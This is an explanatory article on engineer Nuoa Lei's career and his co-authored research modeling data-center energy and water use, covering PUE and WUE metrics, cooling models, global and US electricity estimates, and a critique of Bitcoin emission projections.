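# Nuoa Lei: career and research on data-center energy and water use

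## Who is Nuoa Lei, and where has he worked?

Nuoa Lei is an engineer who models how much electricity and water data centers use. Data centers are buildings full of computers that store and process data for websites, companies and AI services. In 2020 Lei was a doctoral student in mechanical engineering at Northwestern University in Illinois. By 2024 he worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US Department of Energy laboratory in California. He has published mostly with two more senior researchers, his doctoral advisor Eric Masanet and Arman Shehabi, a Berkeley Lab scientist who works on the lab's estimates of national data center electricity use. He co-authored a 2020 paper in *Science* on global data center electricity use and the lab's 2024 report on data centers in the United States with both of them.

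### Why the work needs models

Researchers have to model data-center energy and water use because most operators don't publish their meter readings, or don't publish them in useful detail. Masanet (2026) notes in *Estimating data center water use* that many large operators do not disclose their water use, especially for individual sites. Thousands of companies outside the technology industry also run their own data centers and may never report anything. Masanet cites a 2025 estimate by Lei and co-authors that the United States alone may have around 13,000 midsize data centers of this kind, about as water-intensive as larger ones. Lei, Lu and colleagues (2024) write in *The Water Footprint of Data Center Workloads* that even the industry's standard efficiency ratios appear only "sporadically".

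So analysts start with sales figures, which show roughly how many servers companies have bought, and with specification sheets and benchmark tests, which show how much power each server draws. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. An engineer can calculate how much extra electricity and water this takes, based on the type of equipment and the weather. A data center that draws in cold outdoor air makes little use of its chillers, while one in a hot, humid place may run them most of the year.

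In *A robust modeling framework for energy analysis of data centers*, his doctoral research plan, Lei (2020) argued that earlier work had mostly skipped these steps. He wrote that most large-scale studies extrapolated from outdated figures. The better studies counted equipment but needed a lot of non-public data. Lei attributed this partly to poor models of the equipment and its cooling, and he proposed to build better models.

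The models would still be useful even with full disclosure. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, consumed 355 million gallons of water in 2021, which Lei and colleagues put at 29% of the city's total. That figure measures the burden on the city, but it doesn't separate the effects of climate and cooling design or show how much water a different design would have used. A model can try to do both, and it can also estimate water use at data centers that haven't been built yet.

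The drawback is that a model's results depend on every assumption put into it. Masanet worked through a US example using design choices from published water studies, and the highest possible result was roughly 24 times the lowest.

### Four terms

One imaginary data center will do for all the definitions.

**IT equipment** means the servers, storage devices and network devices, not the cooling and power supply. If the servers use 80 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a year, the storage devices 12 million and the network devices 8 million, IT electricity use is 100 million kWh.

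**Power usage effectiveness (PUE)** is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its IT equipment uses. If the IT equipment uses 100 million kWh and the whole site uses 145 million kWh, the PUE is 1.45, and the extra 45 million kWh went to cooling, losses in the power supply and other overhead. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) put the US average for 2024 at 1.45, though they estimated only 1.145 for facilities serving AI equipment.

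**Site water usage effectiveness (site WUE)** is the number of liters of water consumed at the data center per kWh of IT electricity. Water consumed is water taken in minus water discharged. A site that takes in 65 million liters in a year and sends 15 million to the sewer has consumed 50 million, most of which probably evaporated if the site uses cooling towers. If its IT equipment used 100 million kWh that year, its site WUE is 0.5.

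**Source water usage effectiveness (source WUE)** adds the water consumed in generating the data center's electricity. For this the analyst needs the grid's water consumption factor, the liters of fresh water consumed per kWh generated. Lei and colleagues give a formula that amounts to:

source WUE = site WUE + (PUE × water consumption factor)

With a factor of 2 liters per kWh, the example comes to 0.5 + (1.45 × 2) = 3.4 liters per kWh of IT electricity. The formula includes PUE because power plants supply the cooling system as well as the servers.

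Power plants consume about 85% of the water in this example. If the owner switches to a cooling system that consumes no water but raises the PUE to 1.70, site WUE falls to zero while source WUE stays at 3.4 (1.70 × 2). The company could truthfully announce that it had eliminated its onsite water consumption, even though the total had not changed.

The result is very sensitive to the water consumption factor. Lei and colleagues cite ranges of 0.18 to 2.0 liters per kWh for thermoelectric plants, which make electricity from heat, and 0.67 to 1,194 for hydropower. Masanet explains that published hydropower figures depend heavily on accounting conventions, such as how much of a reservoir's evaporation the analyst assigns to electricity when the reservoir is also used for irrigation or flood control.

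Masanet found that more than a third of the studies estimating onsite water use had mistakenly divided by the data center's total electricity instead of its IT electricity. He often traces this mistake to a figure for 2014 in an earlier Berkeley Lab report, of which Shehabi was the lead author. In the example, dividing by total electricity would lower the result from 0.5 liters per kWh to about 0.34, even though the data center consumed the same amount of water.

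None of these ratios measures how much computing a data center does with its electricity. A data center full of old, mostly idle servers can have an excellent PUE. Lei and colleagues called the two water ratios "incomplete" for this reason and proposed measuring liters per unit of computing work. Lei's 2025 water study develops this idea.

### From Northwestern to Berkeley Lab

Lei was already publishing with Masanet and Shehabi in September 2019, when a paper by the three and several co-authors disputed projections of Bitcoin's carbon dioxide emissions. That paper is the oldest item on his Berkeley Lab staff page, *Nuoa Lei*. The following February, Northwestern University's press release *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020), about the *Science* paper, described him as a Ph.D. student who had worked on the research with Masanet at Northwestern.

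The fullest source on Lei's time as a student is the research plan he posted on 11 June 2020, in connection with a conference on information technology and sustainability. It lists him in Northwestern's Department of Mechanical Engineering, with Masanet as his advisor, and in it he thanks Leslie and Mac McQuown for funding. The plan had four parts: a model of IT equipment, a model of cooling and power supply, a worldwide estimate combining the two, and a method for identifying what caused changes in electricity use over time.

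By then he had finished the cooling model and contributed to the worldwide estimate in *Science*, but he described the server model as "still under construction." He intended to base it partly on physics. Two later server models that he co-authored rely instead on a public benchmark database. In 2024 Lei and colleagues fitted statistical curves to the database to estimate a server's power and efficiency from its year of installation and how heavily it is used. *Generalizable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Data Center Server Power* (Lei, Shehabi and colleagues, 2025) applies machine learning to the same database.

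Sources after June 2020 give few details of his education. *Nuoa Lei*, a profile by the Research Coordination Network on the Digital Economy and the Environment, calls him "Dr. Lei" and describes a background in mechanical engineering, statistics, and built environment and energy engineering. It names no degrees, universities or years, and neither does his staff page. Web searches turn up no dissertation record or curriculum vitae, so his earlier degrees and the title and date of his dissertation are unknown. It is safe to infer from the 2020 documents that his doctorate came from Northwestern, but no later record confirms it.

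His start date at Berkeley Lab is also uncertain. The earliest document showing him there is the preprint (a paper posted before journal publication) on the water footprint of data center workloads, which Lei and colleagues posted on 26 March 2024. He could have moved at any time in the nearly four years before that. He kept publishing with Masanet during that time, in 2021 on the electricity use of blockchain systems and in 2022 on PUE and site WUE across US climates.

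The lab's material mentions Lei several times from 2024 onward. Shehabi (2024) listed him among the colleagues and collaborators in the lab's modeling of data center energy use in *The evolution of data center energy use*, slides for a National Academies workshop that November. The lab's US report followed on 19 December. The 2025 server paper places him in the lab's Energy Technologies Area.

### Masanet and Shehabi

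Lei joined Masanet and Shehabi in a collaboration that began long before his own career. Both had helped write Berkeley Lab's 2007 report to Congress on data center efficiency, one of the first major studies of the subject.

Masanet works on how to estimate the energy and water use of digital technology, and increasingly on how to tell good estimates from bad ones. His 2026 review checks 31 studies of data center water use against 14 proposed best practices. By February 2020 he had moved to the University of California, Santa Barbara. Northwestern University described him that month as holding a chair in sustainability science at Santa Barbara and an adjunct professorship at Northwestern. So for at least the last documented months of Lei's doctoral work, Masanet, his advisor, had his main post at another university. In 2025, Lei and colleagues still listed Masanet under Berkeley Lab, along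 with Santa Barbara's Bren School of Environmental Science and Management.

Shehabi specializes in national estimates of data center energy use. He was a staff scientist at Berkeley Lab in November 2024 and lead author of its 2016 and 2024 reports on US data center electricity use. Those estimates depend on the kind of component models Lei builds, because a national total requires figures for server power and cooling overhead.

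From 2019 to 2025, Lei co-wrote ten papers and reports with Masanet, six of them also with Shehabi. Lei is first author of six of the ten: the two studies of cooling from 2020 and 2022, the blockchain paper, and three papers from 2025 on servers, water use, and small and midsize data centers. On the two publications with the best-known estimates, he is third of five authors (the *Science* paper) and fifth of ten (the 2024 US report). Author order is a rough guide to who did what, but it suggests that Lei's own contribution is mainly in the component models and that the headline totals are the work of a group.

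### His position in 2026

Lei's last documented position is postdoctoral researcher, with a link to Berkeley Lab, but the evidence is slightly out of date. The Research Coordination Network on the Digital Economy and the Environment lists him as a "Postdoctoral Researcher" and links to his page at the lab. That profile was online in January 2026 but is undated, so the description could be older. His Berkeley Lab staff page, online in November 2025, gives no job title. It seems not to have been updated closely, since its publication list stops at December 2024 and he published several papers in 2025.

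Lei did not co-author the lab's next US report, which Smith and seven colleagues published in June 2026. This is weak evidence that he has left. Three others who wrote the 2024 report, including Masanet and the energy analyst Jonathan Koomey, are not listed either. The update also dealt mostly with AI servers and kept the earlier report's methods for cooling, the subject Lei had modeled since his doctorate.

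## How did his doctoral research model the energy and water used for cooling?

In his 2020 research plan, Lei proposed modeling IT equipment by calculating a server's power from physical features such as its number of processor cores. He would then apply Bayesian calibration, a statistical method that adjusts a model's unknown values until its predictions match observed data. To explain changes in electricity use over time, he chose index decomposition analysis, which divides a change among its causes, such as growth in computing, more efficient servers or a shift from small data centers to large ones.

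By June 2020 he had worked out the calibration and decomposition methods and planned to submit them for publication within the next year. The thermodynamics-based model of cooling and power supply was already finished.

### How a data center gets rid of heat

Masanet describes the usual cooling system in a midsize or large data center as three loops that pass heat from one to the next. In the first, fans blow cool air through the servers, or pumps push liquid past them. The warmed air or liquid then transfers its heat to a second loop, which usually contains chilled water. A chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, keeps that water cold, and its compressor uses a lot of electricity. The third loop carries heat from the chiller's hot side to the outdoors.

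In many conventional data centers, the third loop ends in a cooling tower, where warm water falls through a stream of outdoor air. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, and the rest, now cooler, returns to the chiller. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the water and replace it. The drained water counts as discharge rather than consumption.

A water-cooled chiller is connected to a cooling tower, while an air-cooled chiller uses fans to blow its heat into the outdoor air and consumes almost no water. Evaporation can cool a tower's water below the outdoor air temperature, so on a hot day an air-cooled chiller needs more electricity because it has to release its heat into warmer air. According to Berkeley Lab's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, operators prefer air-cooled chillers when the purchase price matters most,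 when water is scarce or when they have no room for towers. Small and midsize sites often use direct expansion units, which send refrigerant through coils in the indoor airstream, like a home air conditioner.

Economizers let the operator switch off the compressor for part of the year. An airside economizer brings in filtered outdoor air whenever it is cooler than the air the servers need. A waterside economizer bypasses the chiller when the weather makes the tower water cold enough, though the tower still evaporates water. Adiabatic cooling evaporates water from a spray or damp pads to cool the incoming air. This uses some water but makes outdoor air cool enough for more hours, especially in dry climates.

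Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a tower that relied on evaporation alone would consume about 1.5 liters for every kWh of heat. Filling the closed loops takes very little water by comparison. Masanet estimates that a large data center with 100 megawatts of IT equipment would need between 468,000 and 1.5 million liters to fill its chilled-water loop. At full load, its cooling towers could evaporate that much in less than half a day. So an operator's statement that its cooling is "closed-loop" doesn't show how much water it consumes, because the loop through the servers may be closed while a tower outside evaporates water all summer.

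### From the weather to a PUE

Lei and Masanet (2020), in *Statistical analysis for predicting location-specific data center PUE and its improvement potential*, turned this physics into a model. It needs three kinds of input: the local weather, the type of economizer, and the details of the site, such as equipment efficiencies and indoor temperature settings. Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Prediction of Overall Energy Consumption of Data Centers in Different Locations*, reused the model and set out its two main equations. In words, they are:

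heat to remove = IT power + power-supply losses + lighting

total power = IT power + power-supply losses + lighting + fans + pumps + chiller

The model starts with the heat to be removed and calculates how much of it the economizer can handle in the current weather. It covers three economizer designs: outdoor air with adiabatic cooling, water from cooling towers, and seawater. For the tower design, it uses the outdoor temperature and humidity to calculate how cold the tower can make the water, then compares that with the temperature of the water returning from the servers. If the tower's water is colder, it can take some or all of the heat, and the chiller removes the rest. The model then divides total power by IT power to get the PUE.

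Suppose the IT equipment draws 1,000 kilowatts (kW), power-supply losses are 80 kW, and lighting uses 10 kW. The cooling system then has to remove 1,090 kW of heat, and fans and pumps use another 90 kW. If the chiller removes all the heat on a hot afternoon, moving five units of heat per unit of electricity, it draws 218 kW and the PUE is 1.40. On a cold night the economizer removes all the heat, the chiller draws nothing, and the PUE falls to 1.18. The annual PUE depends on how many hot and cold hours the location has and on the temperature settings, because an operator who lets the servers run warmer can leave the chiller off for longer.

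Outsiders rarely know a site's real fan efficiency or power-supply losses, so Lei and Masanet used Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws each unknown input at random from a plausible range, calculates the PUE, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. The simulation also weights weather conditions by how often they occur at the location, and the average result is the point estimate.

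Zhang and Liu tested which inputs most influenced the PUE and found that weather was the largest source of uncertainty, though the efficiency of the backup power supply also had a large effect. Weather was almost certain to rank first because they had allowed outdoor temperatures from −40 to 40 °C and any humidity. The result is still helpful to modelers, since weather records are public and equipment specifications mostly aren't.

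Lei and Masanet also built a version that searches for the lowest PUE a site could reach in its climate with the best available technology. Lei thought regulators could use this to set PUE limits.

### The test on 17 hyperscale data centers

Lei and Masanet compared the model with reported PUE values for 17 hyperscale Google and Facebook data centers. According to Lei's research plan, the point estimates were within 4% of the reported values, though the uncertainty ranges could be "quite large". Zhang and Liu add that most of the reported values fell inside the model's 50% prediction interval and almost all inside its 90% interval. If the ranges were perfectly calibrated, one would expect the 50% interval to contain eight or nine of the 17 values and the 90% interval about 15, so the ranges seem to have been about right or a little too wide.

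Some of the width of these ranges probably comes from the seasons. Zhang and Liu also got wide ranges for a whole year, and found the results easier to read after separating summer from winter. An annual PUE averages out seasonal variation, but uncertainty about the equipment remains.

The 4% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the PUE of a very efficient data center is close to 1. Google, in *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, reports an average of 1.10 across its large data centers in 2023. At that level, a 4% error is 0.044, or 44% of the overhead the model is meant to explain. Always guessing 1.10 would be within 4% for any site reporting between about 1.06 and 1.14. An error of this size matters a lot when choosing between two cooling designs, but hardly matters when estimating total electricity use, because it changes the total by only 4%.

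The test also provides little evidence about smaller data centers, where the thermodynamics are the same but the inputs differ. Uptime Institute (2025), which surveys operators, notes that smaller sites use proportionally more energy on cooling, rely on older designs and struggle to attract qualified staff. European figures show a similar pattern. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026), in *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI*, cite an average PUE of 1.36 for data centers in the European Union (EU) but 1.21 for those above 10 megawatts.

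The 2020 model may well work for small data centers, but testing it on 17 hyperscale sites doesn't establish that. A site that uses outdoor air for most of the year provides little test of the chiller part of the model, which matters most at a small site with no economizer. The model's three economizer designs also don't include direct expansion units, which are common at such small sites.

### Adding water

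Lei and Masanet's 2022 paper in *Resources, Conservation and Recycling* extended the method to site WUE and to data centers of different sizes across US climate zones. Electricity and water belong in the same model because the same weather and equipment determine both. On the hot afternoon in the example above, the cooling tower must reject 1,090 kW of heat from the building and 218 kW from the chiller's own electricity, or 1,308 kW in total. At 1.5 liters per kWh of heat, it would evaporate about 1,960 liters in an hour, or 1.96 liters per kWh of IT electricity. If a waterside economizer replaced the chiller, the tower would reject only the 1,090 kW from the building, and water use would fall to about 1.64 liters per kWh of IT electricity. An airside economizer would need no tower, though the incoming air might need some humidifying.

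Chen and Wemhoff (2023) summarize the main results of the 2022 paper in *The sustainability benefits of economization in data centers containing chilled water systems*. Water-cooled chillers had among the highest site WUE values in every climate zone, and airside economizers could reduce both PUE and site WUE by about 30%.

The 30% cut in PUE is possible only in a data center that starts above about 1.43, because PUE can't fall below 1.0. Chen and Wemhoff's own simulations gave smaller savings. They modeled a data center with 400 kW of IT equipment at 925 US locations and found that using airside and waterside economizers together cut PUE by 11% and site WUE by 22%, averaged by state. The results of the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Chen and Wemhoff counted only cooling in their PUE. They also call their estimates conservative, partly because their model doesn't allow for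 mixing outdoor air with indoor air. Both studies found savings, but 30% isn't a safe assumption for planning.

### Eight cooling systems compared

In their 2024 preprint on water, Lei and colleagues reviewed these simulations and added more. They compared eight cooling systems in 19 climate zones, from extremely hot and humid to subarctic. Three used an air-cooled chiller, either alone, with an airside economizer, or with an airside economizer and adiabatic cooling. Four used a water-cooled chiller, in the same three arrangements or with a waterside economizer. The eighth used direct expansion.

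Without economizers, air-cooled chillers and direct expansion units had low site WUE but usually higher PUE, while water-cooled chillers had higher site WUE but usually lower PUE. Economizers and adiabatic cooling could lower both ratios, and the largest savings came from using an airside economizer and adiabatic cooling together. The water saving must depend on the original cooling system, though, because an air-cooled chiller consumes almost no water, so adding adiabatic cooling to it would save electricity but increase water consumption.

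The trade-off also disappears within a single type of system, where PUE and site WUE rose together because hot or humid weather and poor operation make the cooling equipment use more energy and water. The results for different designs overlapped too. A well-run data center in a cool place can match one with a better cooling system in a hot place, so the type of equipment isn't enough to predict either ratio.

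The comparison left out liquid cooling, which is now important for AI servers. In 2024, Lei and colleagues doubted that it would save much onsite water without major advances in humidification and cooling towers. By 2026, Masanet was more optimistic. He calculates that if servers can run on liquid at 45 °C, a dry cooler could cool that liquid whenever the outdoor air is below about 40 °C. A dry cooler blows outdoor air over a sealed coil and evaporates no water, so such a site could have both a low PUE and a site WUE near zero.

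### Who has used the models

Berkeley Lab has been the most important user of the thermodynamic models. For the 2024 US report, it ran them for 18 combinations of data center type and cooling system, now including liquid cooling and dry coolers. Each combination had 50 scenarios with different operating assumptions, and each scenario was run with data from every US weather station. This produced over a million results, which implies more than 1,100 stations. To calculate national averages, the lab also estimated which cooling systems American data centers use, based on manufacturers' revenue figures and expert judgment. Errors in that estimate could make the averages wrong even if the thermodynamic models were accurate.

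Other researchers have used the models or borrowed their results. Zhang and Liu applied the 2020 model to 60 locations, 49 of them in China. They found that its results agreed with the PUE values available to them, but they could not test it more strictly because Chinese data centers had released no hourly figures. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) takes its PUE and WUE ranges from the 2024 US report. Masanet's 2026 review cites three models that analysts can use to fill gaps in operators' data, all with Lei as first author and Masanet as a co-author. Agreement among studies that take their cooling figures from the same family of models is not independent confirmation.

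Masanet also found that about 80% of the studies he assessed used WUE values that didn't fit the places, technologies or years in question, or gave too little information to tell. He recommends using PUE and WUE values from the same conditions, which these models can supply. An analyst who combines the low PUE of a water-cooled chiller with the low site WUE of an air-cooled one may be describing a data center that doesn't exist.

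No regulator appears to have adopted Lei's suggestion to use the model to set PUE limits. The EU instead requires operators to report PUE and WUE under its Energy Efficiency Directive. Onitiu and colleagues cite an average WUE of 0.58 liters per kWh from an early assessment for the European Commission. With such figures for individual sites and details of their cooling equipment, researchers could test the models on the smaller data centers that the 2020 comparison left out.

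## What did the estimates he co-authored find about total electricity use?

Lei and his co-authors found that data centers' electricity use barely grew worldwide from 2010 to 2018, and that it roughly tripled in the US between 2014 and 2023. To estimate a country's total, they combine the PUE from Lei's cooling models with a count of the equipment in its data centers and the power that equipment draws.

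### Counting the equipment

A bottom-up model sorts data centers into types, such as small business server rooms and hyperscale sites, because their cooling overheads differ so much. For each type, the analyst adds up the electricity that the IT equipment uses and multiplies it by that type's PUE. The last step is to add the types together:

total electricity = sum over all types of [(server + storage + network electricity) × PUE]

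Each figure inside the brackets is the number of devices multiplied by their average power and the hours in a year. Analysts estimate the number of devices from shipments. If companies buy 1 million servers a year and keep each one for five years, about 5 million are running at any time.

A server's average power is well below the figure on its specification sheet, which is for every component running at its maximum at once. Berkeley Lab instead estimates a conventional server's power from its utilization. A server that is 30% busy on average draws its idle power plus 30% of the gap between idle and maximum power. If it draws 100 watts when idle and 300 at maximum, its average is 160 watts, or about 1,400 kWh a year.

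The table applies the equation to an imaginary country, using invented numbers in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kWh.

| | Servers | Storage | Network | PUE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sites, first year | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Hyperscale sites, first year | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Small sites, five years later | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Hyperscale sites, five years later | 10 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 15 |

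The IT equipment uses 17% more electricity after five years, but the country's total falls from 26 to 25 TWh because much of the computing has moved to buildings with less overhead. If the amount of computing tripled in that time, scaling up the old total in proportion would give 78 TWh. Allowing for efficiency gains of 10% a year would reduce that to 46 TWh, still nearly twice the counted total of 25 TWh.

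In *How much energy do data centers really use?*, Masanet and Lei (2020) criticized studies that relied on extrapolation, which scales up an old total in line with internet traffic or data center investment. Traffic and investment grow quickly, so the estimates do too. The method also has too little technical detail to capture most efficiency gains.

Few researchers count equipment because it takes so much data and time. Masanet and Lei named a 2011 study by Koomey as the most authoritative such study of the previous decade. The method is also much better at estimating past electricity use than future use, because manufacturers' order books cover only the next few years.

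### Nearly flat from 2010 to 2018

Masanet, Shehabi, Lei, Sarah Smith and Jonathan Koomey published *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* in *Science* in February 2020. According to Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, they estimated that data centers worldwide used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of about 6%, to roughly 1% of the world's electricity. They were responding to widely cited claims that data centers' energy use had doubled in a decade and would triple or quadruple in the next.

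Between 2010 and 2018, internet traffic to and from data centers rose 11-fold, storage capacity rose 26-fold, and the number of compute instances (virtual machines running on physical servers) rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level. Data centers' total electricity use rose by 6%, so the average instance used about 84% less electricity in 2018 than in 2010, a fall of about 20% a year.

Masanet and Lei gave three reasons. Manufacturers made servers and storage drives more efficient. Operators used virtualization software to run many applications on one server, so the number of physical servers rose by only 30%. And most computing moved to large cloud and hyperscale data centers with very efficient cooling, which helped cut the average PUE by 25%.

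They also used the total to test popular claims. One was that data centers emit as much carbon dioxide as the world's airlines, about 900 billion kilograms a year. With data centers using 205 billion kWh (205 TWh), that would mean 4.4 kg per kWh, more than four times the rate of an average coal plant. Another claim, about the emissions from watching Netflix, assumed that the data centers behind the service used 370 TWh a year, 1.8 times the estimate for every data center in the world. These checks hold up well because they don't depend on a precise total. Even if the true figure were 300 TWh, the airline comparison would still require 3 kg per kWh.

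### The next doubling

By Koomey's summary, the *Science* paper found that available efficiency improvements were enough to hold electricity use roughly constant through the next doubling of computing demand after 2018, provided that industry and governments kept pursuing them. The paper is sometimes remembered as a broader prediction that electricity use would stay flat. Masanet told UC Santa Barbara's *The World's Data Plan* that the remaining potential for efficiency gains might last "several more years" and warned of a possible sharp rise in electricity use later in the decade. He and Lei named AI as a particular risk.

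A 6.5-fold increase in eight years means doubling about every three years, so at that pace the next doubling would have ended around 2021. Electricity use was probably rising by then. *Data center energy and AI in 2025* (Mytton, 2025) lists an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate of 240 to 340 TWh for 2022 and another group's estimate of 350 to 500 TWh for 2021. For 2024, Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* gives about 415 TWh, with growth of 12% a year. Applying that rate backward from 2024 gives 210 TWh for 2018, very close to the *Science* figure, so the rise to 415 TWh doesn't by itself suggest that the 2018 estimate was badly wrong.

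The flat period may have ended a little earlier than the *Science* paper suggested, though. Berkeley Lab now estimates that US data centers used about 60 TWh in 2016 and 76 TWh in 2018. That 16 TWh increase is larger than the 11 TWh increase that Masanet, Lei and their co-authors found for the whole world over eight years. Electricity use could have fallen elsewhere, but it seems more likely that their model missed the start of the new growth.

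The claim about the next doubling was conditional and described what was possible, so later events don't refute it. It also measured demand in compute instances, a poor measure of AI work because one AI server can draw as much power as many ordinary ones. But the paper would have badly misled anyone who used it to predict flat electricity use through the 2020s.

### The Bitcoin projections

Lei worked on a dispute about extrapolation before the *Science* paper. In 2018, Camilo Mora and colleagues warned in *Nature Climate Change* that Bitcoin's emissions alone could push global warming above 2 °C, possibly within 11 to 22 years. In *Implausible projections overestimate near-term Bitcoin CO2 emissions*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the model behind that warning and argued that researchers and policymakers should disregard it. Lei was one of four co-authors who led the analysis.

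Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that make enormous numbers of guesses until one guess earns its miner the right to add a block of transactions to the shared record. Mora and colleagues estimated that mining caused 69 million tonnes of emissions in 2017, or about 665 kg for each of the year's 104 million transactions. For later years, they effectively multiplied the per-transaction figure by the number of transactions they expected.

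The most basic objection is that the number of transactions doesn't determine electricity use. The network sets how difficult the guessing is, and a block takes the same number of guesses whether it holds one transaction or thousands. Mora and colleagues used difficulty to calculate the 2017 figure, then switched to transactions for the projections without explaining why.

They also assumed extreme growth. In their fast scenario, transactions rose 750-fold in two years, to 78 billion in 2019. At 665 kg per transaction, Bitcoin would have emitted about 52 billion tonnes that year, nearly 60 times the aviation figure above. They had based their scenarios on how quickly people adopted 40 other technologies. For many of these, they treated the first year with data as the first year of use, which left out the slow early years and made adoption look faster than it was. For example, they dated the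 start of electric power to 1908, when 10% of US households already had it, although Edison had begun supplying homes in 1882.

Masanet and colleagues also objected that Mora and colleagues had included many old rigs that were no longer profitable to run in 2017, and had held the efficiency of rigs and the emissions of power grids constant for a century. When Masanet's group removed the unprofitable rigs, the model's estimate of Bitcoin's 2017 electricity use fell from 114 to 28 TWh. With updated grid data as well, the emissions estimate fell to 15.7 million tonnes, with nearly all of that reduction due to removing the rigs.

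The objection about transactions is enough to invalidate the long-range projection, whatever the right figure for 2017. The 28 TWh result shows how much the choice of rigs mattered, but it isn't a good independent estimate because it comes from correcting one part of a model that Masanet and colleagues considered too flawed to fix.

Lei, Masanet and Koomey followed this critique with a 2021 paper in *Energy Policy* on how to analyze the electricity use of blockchains, the shared records behind Bitcoin and similar systems. Berkeley Lab later cited the paper in support of bottom-up methods. But the lab had to work from the top down for cryptocurrency in its 2024 report, because its shipment data didn't include mining rigs and the industry disclosed too little about its sites.

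### The case for better AI data

Lei's closest thing to a public statement on AI is "To better understand AI's growing energy use, analysts need a data revolution", a 2024 commentary in *Joule* that he wrote with Masanet and Koomey. Masanet is the first author, so it can't be treated as Lei's view alone.

Koomey (2024) reproduces the article's summary in *Our new article in Joule*. The three co-authors concede that a bottom-up model of AI data centers will never be "a perfect crystal ball", but they think such models could soon become much more useful if analysts get certain critical data. Without it, analysts may have to take shortcuts that would make their estimates more uncertain, harder to defend and less useful for explaining what is driving demand. Policymakers, investors, journalists and the public would be worse informed as a result.

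The three authors cite cryptocurrency mining as a warning. Mining grew moderately for a long time, then its electricity demand shot up, and analysts struggled to measure the growth, explain it or suggest ways to limit it. The problem was worst at the local level, where some grids were at risk of stress. AI could add far more demand than mining did, so they want the data and partnerships in place before the same thing happens again.

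In 2019, Lei and his co-authors criticized an exaggerated Bitcoin forecast. Five years later, three of them warned that analysts could also fail to anticipate real growth. The two positions are consistent because both rest on the view that analysts need to know what equipment is running and how people use it.

Slides on Berkeley Lab's estimates, posted by the Environmental Law Institute, point to three key gaps in the data: future shipments of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), how operators run their GPU servers, and where data centers are, how large they are and who supplies their electricity. Operators could fill the last two gaps. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy advocacy group, cites the commentary in *Information is Power* (2026), which argues for data center transparency.

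### The 2024 US report

Congress asked for an updated national estimate in the Energy Act of 2020, and Berkeley Lab published it in December 2024. The lab used the equation above with many more categories. It separated AI servers from conventional ones and sorted data centers into types, from small business rooms to hyperscale sites.

Berkeley Lab estimated that US data centers used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016 and 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. AI accounted for a large part of the growth, but not all of it. Servers with GPUs or similar chips used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. Conventional servers still used more, rising from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 60 TWh in 2023.

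The lab projected that data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12.0% of US electricity. The low end assumes fewer GPU shipments, lighter use of AI servers and more efficient cooling, and the high end assumes the opposite. Each end combines assumptions that all push the total the same way, so a figure in between is more likely, but the lab gave no central estimate.

The lab ran Lei's cooling models and took its ranges for equipment efficiency from his papers. It then adjusted the results to fit within ranges reported by the industry, so their agreement with industry figures doesn't independently test the models. The simulations also assume that equipment runs as designed, which the lab admits is rarely true. Cooling is still a minor source of uncertainty in the national total. An error of 0.1 in the average PUE of 1.4 would change the 2023 total by only about 13 TWh, while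 the low and high projections for 2028 differ by 255 TWh.

The water figures are weaker than the electricity figures. The lab estimated that data centers consumed 66 billion liters on site in 2023, up from 21.2 billion in 2014, and nearly 800 billion more through power generation. It calculated the power-generation figure by multiplying 176 TWh of electricity use by an average of 4.52 liters per kWh. That average is more than twice the top of the range Lei and colleagues cite for thermoelectric plants, so much of it must be evaporation from hydropower reservoirs, and estimates of that evaporation depend heavily on accounting conventions. The lab also had to assume that every data center uses the local grid mix, even if it has its own generators or a contract for wind power.

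The onsite total of 66 billion liters doesn't match the lab's average site WUE of just over 0.36 liters per kWh. IT equipment used about 70% of the 176 TWh, or 123 TWh, which at that rate would mean about 45 billion liters. Dividing the 66 billion liters by all 176 TWh gives 0.375 liters per kWh, much closer to the stated average, and the 2014 figures show the same pattern. The lab may have used total electricity where it should have used IT electricity, a mistake Masanet later found in many other studies, or it may have weighted the average in some other way. Either way, the 66 billion liters should be treated as a rough figure.

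### What changed in 2026

The lab updated its electricity estimates in June 2026, without Lei. Smith and colleagues estimated 192 TWh for 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity, at the low end of the 2024 report's projected range for that year. They also revised earlier years downward. Their 14% growth figure for 2024 implies about 168 TWh for 2023 instead of 176. They expect 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of the earlier range. Their central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

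Nearly all the revisions concern AI servers. The newest market forecasts include far fewer AI chips, up to half as many for 2030, but the chips are more powerful and more expensive. The update also includes the custom AI chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves, which the 2024 report left out. These made up 27% of the roughly 7 million AI chips shipped in 2024. The update assumes AI servers last five years, slightly less than before.

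The other large revision was to the assumed utilization of servers that do inference, the work of running a trained model to answer users' requests. The 2024 report assumed an average of 40%. Industry experts told the lab that the true figure was probably much lower, because companies buy enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many underused the rest of the time. The update therefore assumes that utilization will reach only 20% by 2030.

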